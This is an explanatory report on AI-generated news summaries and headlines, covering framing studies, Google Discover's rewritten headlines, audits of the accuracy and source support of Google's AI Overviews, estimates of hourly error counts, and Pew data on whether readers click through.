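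Models trained on the BBC's own one-sentence summaries framed less often than the same models without that training, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Developers can evidently reduce framing by choosing different training examples. For the same reason, a phone model trained on a larger model's summaries, as Apple's was, may well reproduce the larger model's tendencies.

How much weight these results can bear depends on the agreement between the experts and the three labelling models. Pastorino and Moosavi report a kappa of 0.616. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

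kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The published figures imply that the experts and the models agreed on about 81% of the summaries, compared with about 50% by chance. That is enough to detect broad patterns across thousands of summaries, but not to settle whether a particular summary is framed, because the label would be wrong about one time in five.

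The figure also doesn't measure how far people agree with one another. It compares the labelling models with a single set of expert labels, and two careful readers can disagree about framing. All 320 summaries in the expert check came from models, so the corrected rates for human writers rely on an error rate measured on machine-written text. If the labelling models are better or worse at spotting framing in human prose, the human rates are off by an unknown amount.

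Framed summaries in the benchmark averaged 147 words and the others 83, so shorter summaries were not more likely to be framed, although the link between length and framing was weak. Longer texts have more room for loaded words, and framing in very short ones comes mostly from what they leave out. Both averages are far longer than a notification or one of Google's four-word headlines, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about either.

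### Changes of tone

*Frame In, Frame Out* shows how many summaries have a frame, but the frame might have come from the article. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) compared each summary with its source. They had four models summarize 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon product reviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then classified each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and they counted a mismatch as a change of framing.

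Across all the tests, 21.86% of summaries had a different tone from their source. For news interviews, the rate ranged from 21.9% to 26.2%, depending on the model. All four models turned negative interviews into neutral summaries more often than they turned neutral interviews into negative ones. Less than 1% of the news summaries reversed the tone completely, from positive to negative or from negative to positive.

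Tone is a crude measure of framing. "Netanyahu arrested" and "Netanyahu arrest warrant issued" are both bad news for Netanyahu, so this method would probably have missed the difference. It would also count a change whenever GPT-4o-mini misjudged one of the two texts. Although the study's title refers to bias in users, Alessa and colleagues measured the texts, not people's reactions to them.

The four models were GPT-3.5, Phi-3 and two versions of Llama 3. All are old, and their scores can't represent the much stronger models behind current search products. The scores are a little more informative about the models on phones, because one of the Llama models has three billion parameters, about as many as the Apple model that AI Forensics tested. That Llama model changed the tone of 22.1% of the news interviews.

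### Editors frame and compress too

Newspapers wrote misleading headlines long before language models existed, and they still do. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied social media previews of news stories, which show a headline and a picture. They had AI models describe what a reader would conclude from the preview alone, and then from the whole article. If the conclusions differed substantially, they classed the preview as misleading.

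In 67% of the misleading previews, the main fault was missing background or conditions, as in "vaccine lawyer". The researchers chose equal numbers of misleading and fair previews, so we can't tell from their collection how common misleading ones are. But it includes thousands of misleading but factually correct previews from established news organisations.

This objection has some force. Critics who want summaries without framing are asking for more than editors deliver, as the human framing rates in *Frame In, Frame Out* confirm. A fair test of a machine-written summary is whether it is worse than the headline it replaces.

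An editor who has read the article or spoken to the reporter has a large advantage, because they usually know which words a misleading headline needs. Li and colleagues asked models to repair such headlines by adding no more than three words. Four general-purpose models succeeded about 86% of the time when told what was missing and why it mattered, but only about 41% of the time when they had to find the problem themselves. A few extra words were often enough, but the models had trouble working out which ones to add.

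A model can overgeneralize even when it has the whole article. Peters and Chin-Yee gave several models full medical papers and compared their summaries with those that experts had written of the same papers for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the papers. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts are specialists writing for other specialists, and they meet a higher standard than most headline writers do.

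If the alert summarised as "Netanyahu arrested" mentioned a warrant, as the headline did, it contained everything needed for an accurate summary, even without background knowledge of the story. Anyone who compared the headline with the summary would have caught the mistake in seconds. Willison concluded from this case and the Mangione one that it is irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review.

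Editors are also accountable for what they write, and one who published "Netanyahu arrested" would get complaints from colleagues within minutes and from readers soon afterwards. Regular readers can learn to allow for a newspaper's own framing. But Apple's model summarizes every publisher's alerts with the same tendencies, so someone who follows a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper to hear both sides may miss the same sort of detail from each.

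*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses publishers' printed corrections to classify the mistakes in Japanese news articles. The mistakes include wrong names, wrong dates and words that mean the opposite of what the writer intended. One article gave 2004 instead of 2007 as the year Apple unveiled the first iPhone. Researchers could not do the same for Apple's notification summaries, because Apple publishes no corrections to them.

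## What happened when Google wrote its own news headlines?

Google Discover is a personalised feed of articles, videos and posts that people get without typing a query. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google Discover*, says it appears beneath the search box in Google's app. On many Android phones, it also opens when the owner swipes right from the home screen. In late 2025, Google began putting its own AI-written headlines on news stories in the feed. Google indexes the full articles, so it had much more to check a headline against than Apple's model, which probably had only the alerts to work from.

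When Google first tested AI summaries in Discover, the headline and picture still came from the top article, according to Android Authority. In October 2025, Google announced in *New AI-powered features help you connect with web content* that short previews of trending topics were available in the United States, South Korea and India. Sean Hollister, a senior editor at the technology site The Verge, then noticed that the headlines had changed too. In *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* (2025), he described Google putting headlines of about four words on other people's stories.

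Some of Google's headlines were fine. "Origami model wins prize" was accurate, though it left out that the winner was 14 and that the model could hold 10,000 times its own weight. Others were gibberish, such as "Schedule 1 farming backup" for a story about a game developer's plan in case the Steam store rejected his game.

### Three stories and their new headlines

| Story | What the publisher wrote | Google's headline | Fault |
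|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica on Valve's Steam Machine | It "looks like a console, but don't expect it to be priced like one" | "Steam Machine price revealed" | False statement |
| PC Gamer on a video game | "Baldur's Gate 3 players discover how to build an army of unkillable kids" | "BG3 players exploit children" | Changed emphasis |
| PCMag on American drone rules | The government had not dropped its drone ban | "US reverses foreign drone ban" | False statement |

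The Steam Machine is a gaming computer from Valve, which runs the Steam store. Orland (2025) reported in *Valve’s Steam Machine looks like a console* that Valve had ruled out selling it cheaply and making the money back on games, as console makers often do. The article gave readers some information about the price, but not the price itself. Valve later announced a starting price of $1,049, according to 80 Level. Google's headline was therefore a factual error when it appeared, and Google made much the same mistake on 26 December with "Steam Machine price & HDMI details emerge".

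"BG3 players exploit children" is harder to classify because its wording is defensible, and the fault is framing by omission. The children are characters in the game Baldur's Gate 3, and players had found a way to turn them into an army. PC Gamer's *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours* gives the full original headline, which opens with a joke about child labour, so the dark humour didn't come from Google. Readers who know the game would probably get the joke, but others could easily take the headline as an accusation of real abuse, because Google had removed every clue that the children were fictional.

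In January 2026, Google put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" over a PCMag article that raised the question of whether the ban was gone and answered "No." The headline was false. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, had banned foreign drones, and that ban was still in place. The Commerce Department had dropped its own planned restrictions because the FCC's ban made them redundant.

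Flying's *FCC Partially Reverses Foreign Drone Ban* gives the headline some support, but the exemption it describes falls far short of a reversal. The article reports that the FCC exempted some drones, including those with at least 65% American content. The ban still covered DJI, the Chinese manufacturer.

### "Not a rewrite"

Google's first explanation, in December, was that The Verge's screenshots showed a "small UI [user interface] experiment for a subset of Discover users". Google said the new design changed "the placement of existing headlines", but "Steam Machine price revealed" was not an existing headline at Ars Technica.

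Hollister thought a backlash might end the experiment, because Apple had suspended its news summaries after complaints. Seven weeks later, Hollister (2026) reported in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* that Google now called the headlines part of a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction".

Google also said that the AI-written line over a news topic draws on several sites' coverage and "is not a rewrite" of any one publisher's headline. 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* prints the statement in full.

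Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) broadly accepts this and explains how the cards work. Google groups several outlets' stories into a "trending topic" and writes one title for the group. Tapping the title opens an AI summary, while tapping the outlets' names opens a list of the stories under their original headlines. Tapping the picture opens the first-named outlet's article, which is also the source of the picture.

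Some of the headlines do look like topic titles. Over Hollister's own story about a 3D demonstration of a Lego product, Google wrote "Lego Smart Play launches March 1", which was not the point of his article. Others look very much like rewrites. In December, The Verge's "How Microsoft's developers are using AI" was shortened to "Microsoft developers using AI". *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026), from the Columbia Journalism Review and Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, adds that the cards often link to just one story. Google's description may be right for most of the cards by January, but it doesn't fit all the examples.

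Even where this defence fits, it only answers the charge of rewriting. A single headline for several articles can be true of one and wrong about the one a reader opens. "Glasses-free 3D tech wows" introduced a product from a company called Leia but linked to a story about a different company. In Britain, Google grouped 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez at an Ariana Grande concert. Nicola Agius, who runs search and Discover strategy at the newspaper group Reach, found that one was about Lopez's outfit, another about a dig at Ben Affleck and another about her daughter. She said the AI summary was not relevant to all of them, Press Gazette's *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* reports.

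Grouping may also explain the drone headline. In *Headlines on Chinese Drones May Mislead*, McNabb (2026) complained that week about news reports suggesting that the government had "dropped a plan to crack down on Chinese drones". If Google's model drew on a range of sites, it may have picked up the confusion from some of them and repeated it in the headline of an article written to clear it up. That is a guess, but it shows why using more sources doesn't automatically make a headline more accurate.

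### Whose headline is it?

Publishers' main complaint was that readers would blame them. Their names and pictures appeared on the cards, while the notice "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" appeared only after a tap on "See more". Even then, the notice did not specify which part the AI had written. Other clues included a "+11" after the first outlet's name and a missing "Follow" button, but few readers are likely to realize from these that AI wrote the headline.

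PC Gamer asked its readers not to hold it responsible for "BG3 players exploit children". It objected more strongly to the Steam Machine headline, because Google tells websites not to promise that something has been "revealed" when it hasn't. Sites that ignore such rules may rank lower. The Decoder also pointed out that Discover's own rules are against clickbait.

Jim Fisher, who wrote the PCMag article, told Hollister that Google should use the headline a person wrote or, if it needed something else, the summaries that publishers already supply to search engines. This seems reasonable for a card with one article behind it. For a card with 14 articles, Google would have to choose one publisher's wording over the others', though it already chooses one publisher's picture.

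Publishers also have a commercial interest in their headlines. Hollister compares Google to a bookshop that replaces the covers of the books on display, an argument about marketing as much as about truth. The Verge's parent company is suing Google over advertising technology. His list of bad headlines includes some that were merely dull, such as "New OLED Gaming Monitors Debut", which do readers little harm but may lose the publisher clicks.

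Publishers get much of their Google traffic from Discover. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers in which Discover's share of their traffic from Google rose from 37% to about 68%. Ponsford (2026) reported in *Google now prioritising Youtube and X over publishers on Discover* that the analytics firm Marfeel estimated that AI summaries made up 51% of the feed in the United States, Brazil and Mexico. That isn't quite the share of stories with AI headlines, since a card can carry a summary under a publisher's own headline, but it suggests that the feature was no longer small.

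### Why satisfaction can't find the errors

Google didn't explain in its statement how it measures satisfaction, and it gave no error rate. If it simply asks people whether they liked what they saw, someone who reads "Steam Machine price revealed" and moves on without tapping has no reason to be unhappy, because they don't know the headline is false. They may even prefer it to an accurate one, since news of a price is more exciting than a hint about it.

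Only people who notice an error can mark the feature down for it, so the effect on the average score is:

fall in satisfaction = share of headlines that are false × share of readers who notice × how much less satisfied those readers are

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of headlines are false and 5% of the people who see a false one notice. Suppose 90% of readers are satisfied with a headline that seems fine, and 20% with one they know to be false. False headlines then lower the share of satisfied readers by 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.70, or less than 0.2 percentage points. Doubling the number of false headlines would lower it by about another 0.2 points, which a slightly more readable layout could easily offset.

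The satisfaction score could even rise because fewer people noticed errors. People mostly discover that a headline is false by opening the article, so if the new design led fewer people to open articles, fewer would notice the false headlines.

Satisfaction is still worth measuring because it can detect faults that readers notice, such as the nonsensical headline "Schedule 1 farming backup". By January, Hollister was seeing fewer headlines like that. Google had dropped the limit of about four words and was showing more of the publishers' own headlines. But false headlines persisted, such as one announcing the arrival of a handheld console that had been on sale since 2024. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if Google chose its changes by measuring user satisfaction, although it hasn't said that it did.

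Nobody outside Google has published an error rate for the headlines either. As with Apple's summaries, the examples journalists picked out can't be used to estimate one.

### The test in Search

In March 2026, The Verge's *Google Search is now using AI to replace headlines* reported a separate test in ordinary search results. The Verge had reviewed an AI tool sold as a way to "cheat on everything" and reported in the headline that it "didn't help me cheat on anything". Google shortened this to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool". The short version is not false, but it omits the verdict and could be mistaken for an advertisement. Google also replaced a Verge headline about Microsoft rebranding its Copilot product "in the most Microsoft way possible" with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again".

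Google called the test "small" and "narrow" but would not give its size. The test covered other websites as well as news, and was meant to match titles better to people's searches. The Verge itself found the changed headlines "few and far between". heise online checked two affected articles from Germany on 22 March, and both had their original headlines (*Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI*, 2026).

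Google also argued, correctly, that it had adjusted titles in Search for many years. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 80,000 page titles in which Google had changed 61%. However, those older systems take their wording from the page and its links, and The Verge said that Google had previously only shortened The Verge's headlines or swapped in others that its editors had written. In the new test, Google's software composed "Marketing Teams at it Again" itself. Google had defended its Discover headlines as summaries of several pages, but that defence doesn't apply to a search result, which links to only one. Readers also got no notice of the change, not even one they had to tap to see.

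Google told The Verge that if it ever launched something based on the test, it would not use a generative model. This would prevent invented phrases like the Copilot one, but would still allow "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", which was cut directly from the original headline and is arguably more misleading.

By mid-April, Google had told CJR that it "ran a small experiment" and had no plans to introduce the feature, though it would run similar experiments in future. Publishers had reason to be wary, since Discover's headlines had also begun as a small experiment, although Google had not said it had no plans to keep those.

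False headlines kept appearing in Discover after January. In March, Google told Hollister that Sony's PlayStation Portal was getting a 1080p streaming mode, when it was getting a mode with a higher bitrate. He had also received some of the AI headlines as phone notifications, and tapping them opened a conversation with Gemini.

Google has since explored using more AI-written content in Discover. Sharma (2026), in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less*, reported that in September Google was testing a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI-written overview of a topic instead of the publisher's page. A month later, Southern (2026), in *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover*, found job listings for teams that would generate and recommend such content. In December, Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, reported on company slides about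 how Discover filters out low-quality material, including "AI slop", though these filters presumably don't apply to Google's own headlines.

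## How often are Google's AI Overviews wrong?

Outsiders can audit AI Overviews more easily than Apple's notification summaries, because anyone can run a search and save the answer and the pages it links to. Different audits have found problems in 9% of answers, 11% of claims and more than 40% of statements. Much of this spread arises because some audits look for factual errors and others for unsupported claims.

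The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, gives two examples of false answers, the first supported by the page Google cited and the second contradicted by it. In the first, Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a fake hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, with himself in first place. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and mentioned his victory. In the second, a user asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google answered that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's website, which lists him.

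### Are the answers true?

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often overviews were correct. Oumi makes software that detects unsupported statements, so it has some interest in finding them. It used SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. Oumi calls the set "challenging". One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, when it was 1986.

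Oumi's software ran each question through Google and took a screenshot of the overview and its links. If no overview appeared, it tried again several times. It then collected the cited pages and picked out the passages the overview supposedly drew on. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether the answer was correct, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the sources supported each sentence.

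The Star reports the results of two rounds of 4,326 searches each. In October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, 85% of the answers were correct. In February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3, 91% were correct. With samples this large, chance would rarely move either figure by more than about one percentage point, so the improvement on these questions is probably real.

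Support for the answers moved the other way. Among correct answers, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Combining these figures with the accuracy rates divides all the answers into three groups:

| Answers | Gemini 2, October 2025 | Gemini 3, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
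| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

The newer model gave more accurate answers, but readers who checked the links could fully confirm fewer of them than before.

### Which objections hold?

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said the analysis had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. The New York Times pointed out another weakness, that one AI system was grading another.

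Mistakes in the benchmark probably make overviews look somewhat worse than they are, because a correct overview that disagrees with a wrong answer key counts as an error. If 3% of the answer keys were wrong and Google answered all of those questions correctly, the real error rate with Gemini 3 would be 6% instead of 9%. But wrong answer keys can't easily explain the improvement between the two rounds, since both used the same benchmark.

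The objection to AI grading is weak for accuracy, because GPT-5 only had to compare each answer with a known one, such as a year. It is stronger for support, because judging whether a long web page supports a sentence is harder. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared a publicly available version of HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements. The two agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the human coder judged that the page supported the statement and HallOumi did not.

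The 56% may therefore be too high. However, Oumi checked its judges by hand and used their accuracy rates in its estimates, so it may already have allowed for some of this. The figure could also be too high because Oumi picked out particular passages. If HallOumi++ saw only those passages, it would have missed any support elsewhere on the same page.

Adriance's strongest point is that the test questions are not typical searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model got wrong during pre-screening. Such a test will produce more errors than a typical day's searches, many of which are easy. It may still understate errors about the news, because its answer key is fixed and the facts of a breaking story can change within hours.

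In Google's own analysis, Gemini 3 by itself gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Oumi's 9% error rate for overviews is consistent with Google's argument that they do better because they draw on search results, though the two tests may not be comparable. The Decoder also notes that Oumi's analysis didn't compare overviews with what people would have learned from the ordinary search results, some of which are also wrong.

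### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Xu and colleagues used real trending searches, which addresses much of Google's complaint about atypical questions. The researchers had no set of correct answers for these searches, so they could check the overviews only against their cited pages.

The researchers collected 7,583 overviews between 13 March and 21 April 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3. They then used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to split each overview into claims that state a single fact and make sense on their own. For example, the model split an overview of the NFL Draft, at which American football teams choose new players, into 13 claims, including that the draft would take place in Pittsburgh from 23 to 25 April and that the first round would start at 8 p.m. on the Thursday.

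The same model compared each claim with the text of all the cited pages that the researchers had retrieved, and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contained | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. | The usual length of the ceremony, and the previous year's end time | 4.4% |
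| Ambiguous | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A flight around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three groups, 11.0% of all claims, as unsupported. Of all claims, 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page, and 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve.

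The model made some mistakes when splitting the overviews into claims. For example, the NFL overview also listed ESPN as a broadcaster, but that fact is missing from the 13 claims. A manual check of 100 overviews found that the model missed about 17% of the facts, and that fewer than 2% of the claims it extracted were faulty. The missing facts would distort the result only if they were supported more or less often than the extracted ones.

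People also checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 98, including all 60 in the three unsupported groups. This is good evidence that the labels are mostly right, but only 20 were checked in each group, so even a group with no disagreements could have an error rate of up to about 14%.

The 7.0% is much less certain than the 4.1%, because the researchers did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, which supplied about 14% of the links. If Google took a fact from a YouTube video, the model would have labelled it "omitted" unless another cited page mentioned it. About 62% of the omitted claims come from overviews with at least one link to these platforms. If the uncollected pages supported all of those claims, the 7.0% would fall to about 2.7%.

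On the same generous assumption, Xu and colleagues calculate that the total for unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That is too low by their own definitions, because the calculation also removes claims that a cited page contradicts. If another page supports such a claim, it should be labeled "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. Counting the whole 4.1% as unsupported gives a total of about 6.7%.

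Pages that change constantly also inflate the share of claims counted as unsupported. A weather forecast may be accurate when Google displays it but differ from the cited page by the time a researcher's software retrieves that page. In the Climate category, where most searches were about weather, only 48% of claims counted as supported. The effect on the total is probably small, since only 128 overviews were in that category.

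Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, so even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many answers. At least one claim was unsupported in 58% of the overviews, which is close to the 56% of correct answers that Oumi found lacked full support. The 11% and 56% figures are closer than they look because the first counts claims and the second counts whole answers. Some difference remains, since Agnoli and colleagues put the share of supported statements in Oumi's analysis at 67%, compared with 89% of the claims in this study.

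Xu and colleagues have no separate category for news. Politics had the second-highest share of supported claims among their 19 categories, just behind Health. The study found support for 93.65% of political claims, which leaves about one in 16 unsupported. This result comes from 162 overviews, because Google showed one for only 7.5% of political searches, and it may mainly reflect the political questions that Google thinks it can answer safely. The method also can't detect framing.

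The credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether they supported the claims, so choosing better sources would not be enough to fix unsupported claims. Google would also need a model that follows its sources more closely.

### Baby care and other health questions

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared overviews with featured snippets, Google's older kind of answer, which quotes a single web page. They ran 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy on 8 and 9 April 2025, well before the move to Gemini 3. Overviews appeared for 84% of the searches, and 322 searches returned both an overview and a snippet. Human coders, without an AI grader, found that the two were inconsistent in about a third of those 322 cases.

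This rate measures disagreement between overviews and snippets, so it can't be used to work out how many overviews were wrong. Flat contradictions, such as conflicting advice about eating feta cheese during pregnancy, made up only 1.8% of the pairs. Mismatched numbers, such as different ages or durations, made up 18.7%. Another 11.8% differed in other ways, such as how serious they made a risk sound. In a flat contradiction, one answer must be wrong, but it could be the snippet. Snippets relied more heavily on shopping and business sites than the ordinary results did.

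Only 11% of the overviews suggested consulting a health professional, but some questions, such as when babies start to crawl, don't need that advice. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which answers should include it.

In a much more recent audit, Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026, so their results reflect Gemini 3 or a later model. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's test for AI systems, and doctors had written a marking scheme for each one. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

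The marking schemes for 2,065 of these overviews included a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. GPT-4.1, which did the marking, found such a claim in 22.2% of those overviews. This is not an error rate for health overviews in general, because it covers only questions where doctors had foreseen a particular mistake. Overviews did better in emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases, or all but about 21.

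On support, HallOumi classed 47.1% of the cited statements it could check as supported. The researchers knew from their comparison with human coders that this was too strict. HallOumi had recognised 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those that people considered unsupported (its specificity). A standard formula corrects for both kinds of mistake:

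corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these figures, the correction gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or about 57% of statements supported. The plausible range is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction depends on only 100 hand-checked statements. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

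Xu and colleagues found support for almost 95% of health claims, so the gap between the two studies is very large. Differences in the questions explain part of it. Half of the Northwestern questions were at least 31 words long, while the trending searches were mostly much shorter and produced only 74 health overviews. The two teams also defined support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview, which shows whether Google had a source at all. Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages attached to that particular statement, which shows whether a reader who clicks the link next to a sentence will find support for it.

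Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether well-supported overviews scored better on the doctors' criteria, and found practically no relationship (a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match). Overviews without any citations scored about as well as those with them. Mistakes by the automatic graders would push the correlation toward zero, so the study may have missed a weak relationship. Even so, it gives readers of health overviews little reason to treat links as a sign that the answer is right.

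One possible explanation is that Gemini writes much of the answer from what it learned in training, and Google's system finds matching links afterwards. This would also explain why accuracy rose while support fell after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The researchers could not test this explanation, and they offer others, such as out-of-date web pages.

### Are there tens of millions of errors an hour?

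The Star repeats a striking estimate, that Google "provides tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, which is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But this is the right total only if every search shows an overview. The calculation needs one more term:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × activation rate × error rate

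The activation rate is the share of searches on which an overview appears. The table shows how much this share matters, first using the SimpleQA error rate and then a hypothetical error rate of 3% for easier questions.

| Activation rate | Wrong answers an hour if 9% are wrong | Wrong answers an hour if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million |
| 41% | 21 million | 7 million |
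| 18% | 9 million | 3 million |
| 13.7% | 7 million | 2 million |

Xu and colleagues measured the lowest rate, for trending searches, fewer than 8% of which were questions. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and for 9.5% of the others. The middle two rates are what one would expect if more of the searches were questions: 18% if about 15% were, and 41% if 57% were.

How often overviews appear also depends on the length and subject of the search. They appeared for 3.4% of two-word searches and 58.1% of those with six words or more. About half of the trending searches were about sport, where the rate was below 10%. The two health audits found rates of 84% and 96.4%, partly because they used full questions on topics for which Google readily shows overviews. None of these samples represents all Google searches, so the overall rate could be far from 13.7%.

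Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a lower estimate from the same data, of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. This equals 9% of half of all searches, so Chandler appears to assume that half of searches show an overview.

The error rate is just as uncertain as the activation rate. SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard, and Oumi repeated searches that had not produced an overview at first. It may therefore have collected answers that Google often chooses not to show. Some evidence suggests that Google holds back its worse overviews. Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that were in the code of results pages but hidden from users. About 16% of these had little relevance to the search, compared with about 1% of the visible ones.

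A few million wrong answers an hour is therefore a better guess than tens of millions, but still a guess. Even a 1% error rate would produce nearly 800,000 wrong answers an hour at the lowest activation rate in the table. These totals mostly reflect how many people use Google. The error rate for a particular kind of question is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an overview that answers one.

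### Two errors about the news

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787-8 Dreamliner crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad. NDTV (2025) reported that a Reddit user had searched for "last airbus fatal crash" and posted a screenshot of Google's answer, which wrongly described the accident as the most recent fatal crash of a plane made by Airbus, Boeing's main competitor.

The evidence for this error is one user's screenshot, which NDTV presented as the user's claim. The AI Incident Database also lists the error, in *AI Overviews hallucinates that Airbus, not Boeing, involved in fatal Air India* (2025), which links to a report by the technology site Ars Technica. Repeating the search later would not confirm or rule out the error, because overviews change so often. When Xu and colleagues saw an overview for the same search on two different dates, the wording was identical in only 0.06%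 of cases.

If the screenshot is genuine, the wording of the search probably contributed to the error. The user searched for an Airbus crash on a day when many new web pages described a fatal crash. A model looking for the latest crash could have found the right accident but taken the manufacturer from the question. SimpleQA would probably not catch this kind of mistake, because its answer key can't include a crash that happened the same morning.

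Google made a different mistake about the same crash in overviews for Google Lens, its tool for searching with pictures. According to Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, people were sharing a video that supposedly showed the plane before it crashed. When the British fact-checkers searched with a frame from the video, the overview correctly identified the plane as a Boeing 787 but wrongly identified it as the one that had crashed. The video showed a plane leaving Heathrow in May 2024.

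The other error came to light late in 2025, when Google still used Gemini 2 or had only just replaced it. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story about the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death and asked Google when he had died. According to The Star, the overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Hogan had in fact died, and directly below the overview Google displayed a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

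Punwasi noticed the contradiction because he had already seen the news and looked further down the page. Someone who had heard only a rumour might well have believed the overview's denial and read no further. Overviews also appear more often on some days when a big story breaks. On 2 April 2026, when NASA launched Artemis II, Xu and colleagues found them on 32.1% of trending searches, more than twice their study's average.

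## How many readers stop at the summary?

Most people who see an overview don't click through to another website, but many Google searches without an overview also end without a click. To find out how many readers stop because of the overview, researchers have to work out what readers would have done if Google hadn't shown it.

### What Pew's panel did next

The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, has the best-known figures. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants came from a panel that the polling firm Ipsos had recruited by home address to make it as representative as possible, and they installed tracking software on their own devices. They visited Google results pages 91,121 times, for 68,879 distinct queries. About 18% of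 the searches produced an AI overview.

The researchers classified each visit by what the person did next:

| Next action | How Pew defined it | With an overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked a cited source | The next page matched one of the first three links in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked a search result | The next page matched a link on the first page of results | 8% | 15% |
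| Ended the session | The person left the browser for at least five seconds | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to an unlisted site | Any other next page | about 65% | about 69% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others. About two-thirds of visits with an overview led to another Google search or to a site that wasn't in the results, so people who clicked nothing had not necessarily stopped looking. Some of them may have searched again because the overview didn't satisfy them. The 26% probably includes people who came back, since five seconds away from the browser could be just a pause to answer a text message.

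The 1% could be too low, because Pew counted only the first three cited links. It could also be too high, because a page may appear in both the overview and the ordinary results, and the browsing records show which page the person opened but not which link they clicked. The timing adds some error to every row, because Pew collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and Google may have added or dropped some overviews by then. If those errors were random, they would make the two columns look more alike, and the real gap would be wider than the one reported.

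But even a perfectly measured gap wouldn't show that overviews cause people to click less, because Google doesn't choose at random which searches get an overview. Overviews appear far more often for questions. Someone who asks how many teaspoons make a tablespoon might have clicked nothing anyway, while someone who types "facebook" wants a link and will click it. So we would expect fewer clicks on pages with overviews even if nobody read the overviews.

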